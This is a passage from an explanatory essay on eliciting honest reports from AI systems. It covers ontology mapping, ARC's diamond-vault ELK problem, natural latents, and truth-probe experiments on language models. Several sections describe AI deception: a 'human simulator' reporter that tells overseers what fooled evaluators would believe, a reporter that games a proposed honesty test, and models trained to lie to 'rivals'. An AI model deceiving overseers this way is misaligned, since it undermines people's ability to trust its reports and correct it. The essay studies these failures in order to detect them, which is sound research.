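The search always returns some map, even if the two models have nothing relevant in common. Suppose an agent from Demski's ghost-fearing society has an old model with two states, contented ghosts and angry ghosts. Offerings make the ghosts contented and neglect makes them angry, and the harvest is good with probability 0.8 if they are contented and 0.2 if they are angry. Its new model has a single state, in which half of all harvests are good whatever anyone does. De Blanc's criterion matches this state to contented ghosts with probability 0.5 and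 angry ghosts with probability 0.5. If contented ghosts were worth 1 and angry ghosts 0, the agent now assigns 0.5 to every outcome. The new model contains no ghosts, but the agent assigns the same value it would if it were unsure of the ghosts' mood.

The disagreement that remains after the search does not clearly separate a failed map from a sensible one. It comes to about 3.2 for the ghosts, where the map fails, and about 6.9 for de Blanc's corridor, where the map is sensible. The corridor involves more comparisons, but even the average disagreement per comparison differs only modestly, at 0.35 for the ghosts and 0.25 for the corridor.

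A map can also be ambiguous, because the criterion uses only the structure of the models, not the names of their states. If "in pain" and "not in pain" lead to the same predictions in both models, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that matches each to its counterpart.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires a list of states for both models, and nobody has one for the human mind or for a trained neural network. A more practical idea is to train the AI to answer questions in human terms and rely on that training to produce the translation.

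### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates the many locks and machines of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to a video they like. Some of those actions may let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

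The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict what the camera will show after the theft, so information about the picture is somewhere in its internal numbers. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads those numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They call the problem of training an honest reporter *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

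The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect simple cases in which people are sure what happened, have them write down the answers, and reward the reporter for matching them. Two very different reporters would match every answer. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe.

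| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the top two rows, but they can't contain a correctly labelled case like the bottom row if the picture fools the labellers. Likewise, in the baited reserve, a direct translator would report the true chance of 0.5, while a human simulator would report the fooled evaluator's 0.82.

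Mistakes in the labels can make things worse by leading training to favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 clips in a way that a program can learn to predict, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,900.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player proposes a way of training the reporter and the other describes a case where it would fail. A single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. They defend this strict standard on the grounds that a method that works on today's systems may fail soon after AI becomes more capable than people, leaving little time to find another.

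One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened and can label clips that observers would get wrong. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that imitates a more careful human who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

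People could then use AI assistants to learn more physics. But training a network to predict something may require far less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow, so the predictor could stay ahead of its human judges. In the last proposal in this series, people skip the explanation and adopt whatever model predicts best. That model might not contain anything called a diamond, in which case people would again have an excellent model in which they can't find the thing they care about.

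Another approach keeps the data and adds a preference for some reporters over others. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator, unlike the simulator, distinguishes cases that look the same on camera. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by using the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness. It picks one of the situations a human would consider possible after seeing the video and answers as if it were real.

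None of these thought experiments shows how likely training is to produce a human simulator. Translating might be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning, in which case ordinary training could favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues considered this plausible, and in 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later put the problem into mathematics. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model. In their setting an evaluator gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They prove two results:

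- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that has no preference among optimally performing AIs may produce a simulator.

The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this. The last theorem establishes only that its conclusion "may" hold, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the network if they can prefer one optimal AI to another. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. They also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so a question always refers to something in the AI's model. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question didn't.

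Christiano and colleagues similarly limit the problem to plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and leave aside borderline and confusing cases. A reporter that is honest about such facts would help greatly with baited cameras, but not with disputed concepts such as insect suffering.

### Concepts that other models must contain

People seem to share many concepts without comparing their models. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests they already had a good idea of what words might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks arrive at similar internal representations. They ask when one agent can be sure, before seeing another agent's model, that a variable in its own model can be computed from the variables in the other.

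Call the agents Alice and Bob. Both observe two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree about the probability of everything they might see there. They may explain it by quite different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The *mediation* condition says that $\Lambda$ explains everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, so that once $\Lambda$ is known they are independent:

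$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The *redundancy* condition says that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In practice it will leave a little uncertainty, and the condition becomes

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon,$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average entropy of $\Lambda$ that remains after one has seen $X_1$, measured in bits, and $\epsilon$ is small.

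For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the last 500. The two halves are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Either half also nearly determines the bias. If the first half contains 290 heads, the estimated bias is 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the last 500 flips will almost certainly give nearly the same estimate.

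However, no number of flips determines the bias exactly, so the bias must be rounded before redundancy can hold. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the bias rounded to the nearest tenth has an entropy of about 3.4 bits, and seeing either half of the flips reduces this to about 0.5 bits. Coarser rounding leaves less uncertainty but weakens mediation. For example, coins with biases of 0.56 and 0.64 both round to 0.6, so the first 500 flips still help predict the next 500 even when the rounded bias is known.

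Under Theorem 1 of the paper, a variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so they share the information in it. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it explains everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, so it must contain that information too.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a case where the match is only approximate. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree, and knowing one leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

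By Theorem 2, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use any variable that satisfies mediation, including $X_1$ itself, the raw record of the first 500 flips, so Alice's variable must be computable from $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be computable from $X_2$ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

This proof also shows that the guarantee may be of little practical use to Alice. If Bob's model contains only the record of 500 flips, the bias can be worked out from that record, but someone still has to count the heads. For a neural network with millions of internal numbers, the theorem could guarantee that "tree" is a function of those numbers without helping anyone find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

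Assuming that Alice and Bob agree about the observations is also a real restriction. They need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but people most need a translation when an AI predicts something better than they do.

### Pain that leaves few traces

The examples in this theory tend to be gases, dice and coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay of June 2026, criticizes this and proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics. The list begins with balls and oranges, goes on to dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The essay is a plan and has no results yet. One reader doubts that even "chair" would pass, since chairs have little in common except that a person can sit on them. Another points out that "honesty" includes a judgement of approval.

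To test the concept of suffering with invented numbers, suppose half the calves on a farm are in pain and an observer has two signs of it, such as a limp and a distress call. If each sign is right 95% of the time, either one alone reduces the uncertainty about whether a calf is in pain from 1 bit to about 0.29. If each is right only 60% of the time, 0.97 bits remain, and redundancy clearly fails.

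Faint traces are not a problem if there are many of them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one can group observations, as with the two halves of the coin flips. Suppose there are 202 signs, each right 60% of the time and independent of the others once one knows whether the calf is in pain. If the observer splits them into two groups of 101, the majority in each group is wrong about 2% of the time, leaving at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the calf is in pain.

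But an animal that hides its pain suppresses many signs at once. Suppose calves in pain hide it half the time, and the signs together reveal with certainty whether a calf is *showing* pain. A calf that shows none still has a one-in-three chance of being in pain, and the average uncertainty about whether a calf is in pain stays at 0.69 bits no matter how many signs the observer adds. Mediation also fails, because the signs are still correlated among calves in pain. Displayed pain explains that correlation, so a search for natural latents would find displayed pain instead of pain itself.

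By Theorem 2, another agent could then predict every sign as well as the farmer does without having any variable that would reveal which calves are in pain. A measurement that doesn't depend on what the calf displays, perhaps of its brain, could change this by adding a new kind of trace. Pain might then be a natural latent over observations that nobody makes today.

Species richness has a different difficulty, which is that small samples miss scarce species. If two teams each identify 100 random animals in the reserve with one dominant species and nine that make up 1% each, each team has a 0.63 probability of finding any given scarce species. Each will find about 6.7 of the ten species on average, and often not the same ones. The common species' share will be nearly the same in both samples, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Either sample therefore gives a good estimate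 of the diversity index of order 2, which depends mostly on common species, but a much worse estimate of the species count. Larger samples would give good estimates of both.

With small samples, the order-2 index is therefore the easier of the two to translate into another agent's model. It isn't necessarily the better measure for a conservationist who fears extinctions, because the species she worries about most leave the fewest traces.

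### Reading truth out of language models

Experiments on language models have mostly looked for one concept, whether a statement is true. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers at one layer, with weights chosen so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. Researchers often measure success by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

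*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a small version of the reporter problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which bit changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning the letter.

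With allies, the true bit is always the rewarded answer, so we can't tell from the labels whether a probe fitted only on ally trials detects the truth or the rewarded answer. With rivals, the two are opposites. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, testing both on new rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only (AUROC) | Probe fitted on both (AUROC) |
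|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, gives rivals one fixed answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, gives rivals one fixed answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column shows that a linear probe could still read the true bit, so an AUROC of 0.006 doesn't imply that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth. The bottom two rows show that ambiguous labels don't always lead to the wrong reading.

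Validation on familiar cases did not reveal which probe would fail. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B one of several instructions to deceive rivals. For one of these instructions, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under that instruction with a probe fitted under a different one. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

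The good probes needed rival trials with correct labels, which the owner of the vault doesn't have. They also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. When the model had to infer the bit, no model deceived reliably, so the experiment couldn't test this more interesting case.

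In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of Llama 3.1 to test methods that need no labels for the hard cases. Some of these methods fit a probe to easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it carries over to harder ones. Others use no labels at all. Contrast-consistent search, for example, gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores.

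Truth takes opposite values for "Yes" and "No" answers, but so do other features, such as what a character in the prompt believes. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested whether methods meant to find truth would find other features instead. They took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, picked one of the two at random, and added a remark that a character agreed with it. In other versions, they added punctuation to that solution or changed its tense. Performance fell most when the added feature stood out most. They also used public political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

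One further test used training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were harmless. Another mixed mathematics with political opinions, where a good method should be confident only about the mathematics. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly. The scoring also somewhat favored the methods. A probe found without labels doesn't show which end of its scale means "true", and Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better score, which someone without labels couldn't do.

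A probe fitted to one kind of true and false statement can fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B fitted to any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they missed lies told to please the user. One probe fitted to another form of lying scored only about 0.28 on the five types. A probe fitted to all the types together did well on all of them, so the model has a general truth direction, but finding it took labelled examples of each type. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to simple factual sentences were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the same kind of sentence with a "not" in it, while those from the middle layers worked well on both.

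### Predicting labels and finding the thing people value

Success at predicting labels is weak evidence about which variable a probe has found. The labels themselves record what people know, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that they are a poor guide to what the model knows. A model may be wrong about which country Bissau is in, and a probe that gives the correct answer anyway isn't reporting the model's view. The way researchers produce labels can also mislead the probe. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that if all the false answers in the training data are made up, they will often be answers the model considers unlikely, so the probe may learn likelihood instead of correctness. (The paper describes this as a risk and doesn't test it.)

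Suppose vets mark 1,000 video clips of calves as "pain" or "no pain", mainly by looking for a limp, and a probe on a large model predicts their marks 98% of the time. The probe might be detecting any of at least four things: whether the calf limps, whether a vet would say it is in pain, whether it is injured, or whether it feels pain. Another thousand clips of the same kind would not rule out any of them.

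An experimenter can distinguish some of the things a probe might be tracking by finding cases where they differ, as Jayabahu did with the rival trials. A calf with a stiff joint may limp without pain, and a good painkiller should leave that limp unchanged. If a probe's score stays high for such a calf, the probe is tracking the limp or the vet's opinion of it. Similarly, an experimenter can use a calf with a numbed injury to distinguish injury from pain. Each of these tests requires someone to know the right answer without relying on the vets' marks. For the diamond, that is always possible in principle, because someone can open the vault.

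The last step is harder for suffering. If a probe's reading falls when the painkiller takes effect, the probe may be measuring felt pain or an unfelt negative state, since we would expect a painkiller to reduce both. Under Demski's criterion, people could still accept the probe if they believed it tracks what they care about, but people who care only about felt pain would need different evidence from people who care about any negative state.
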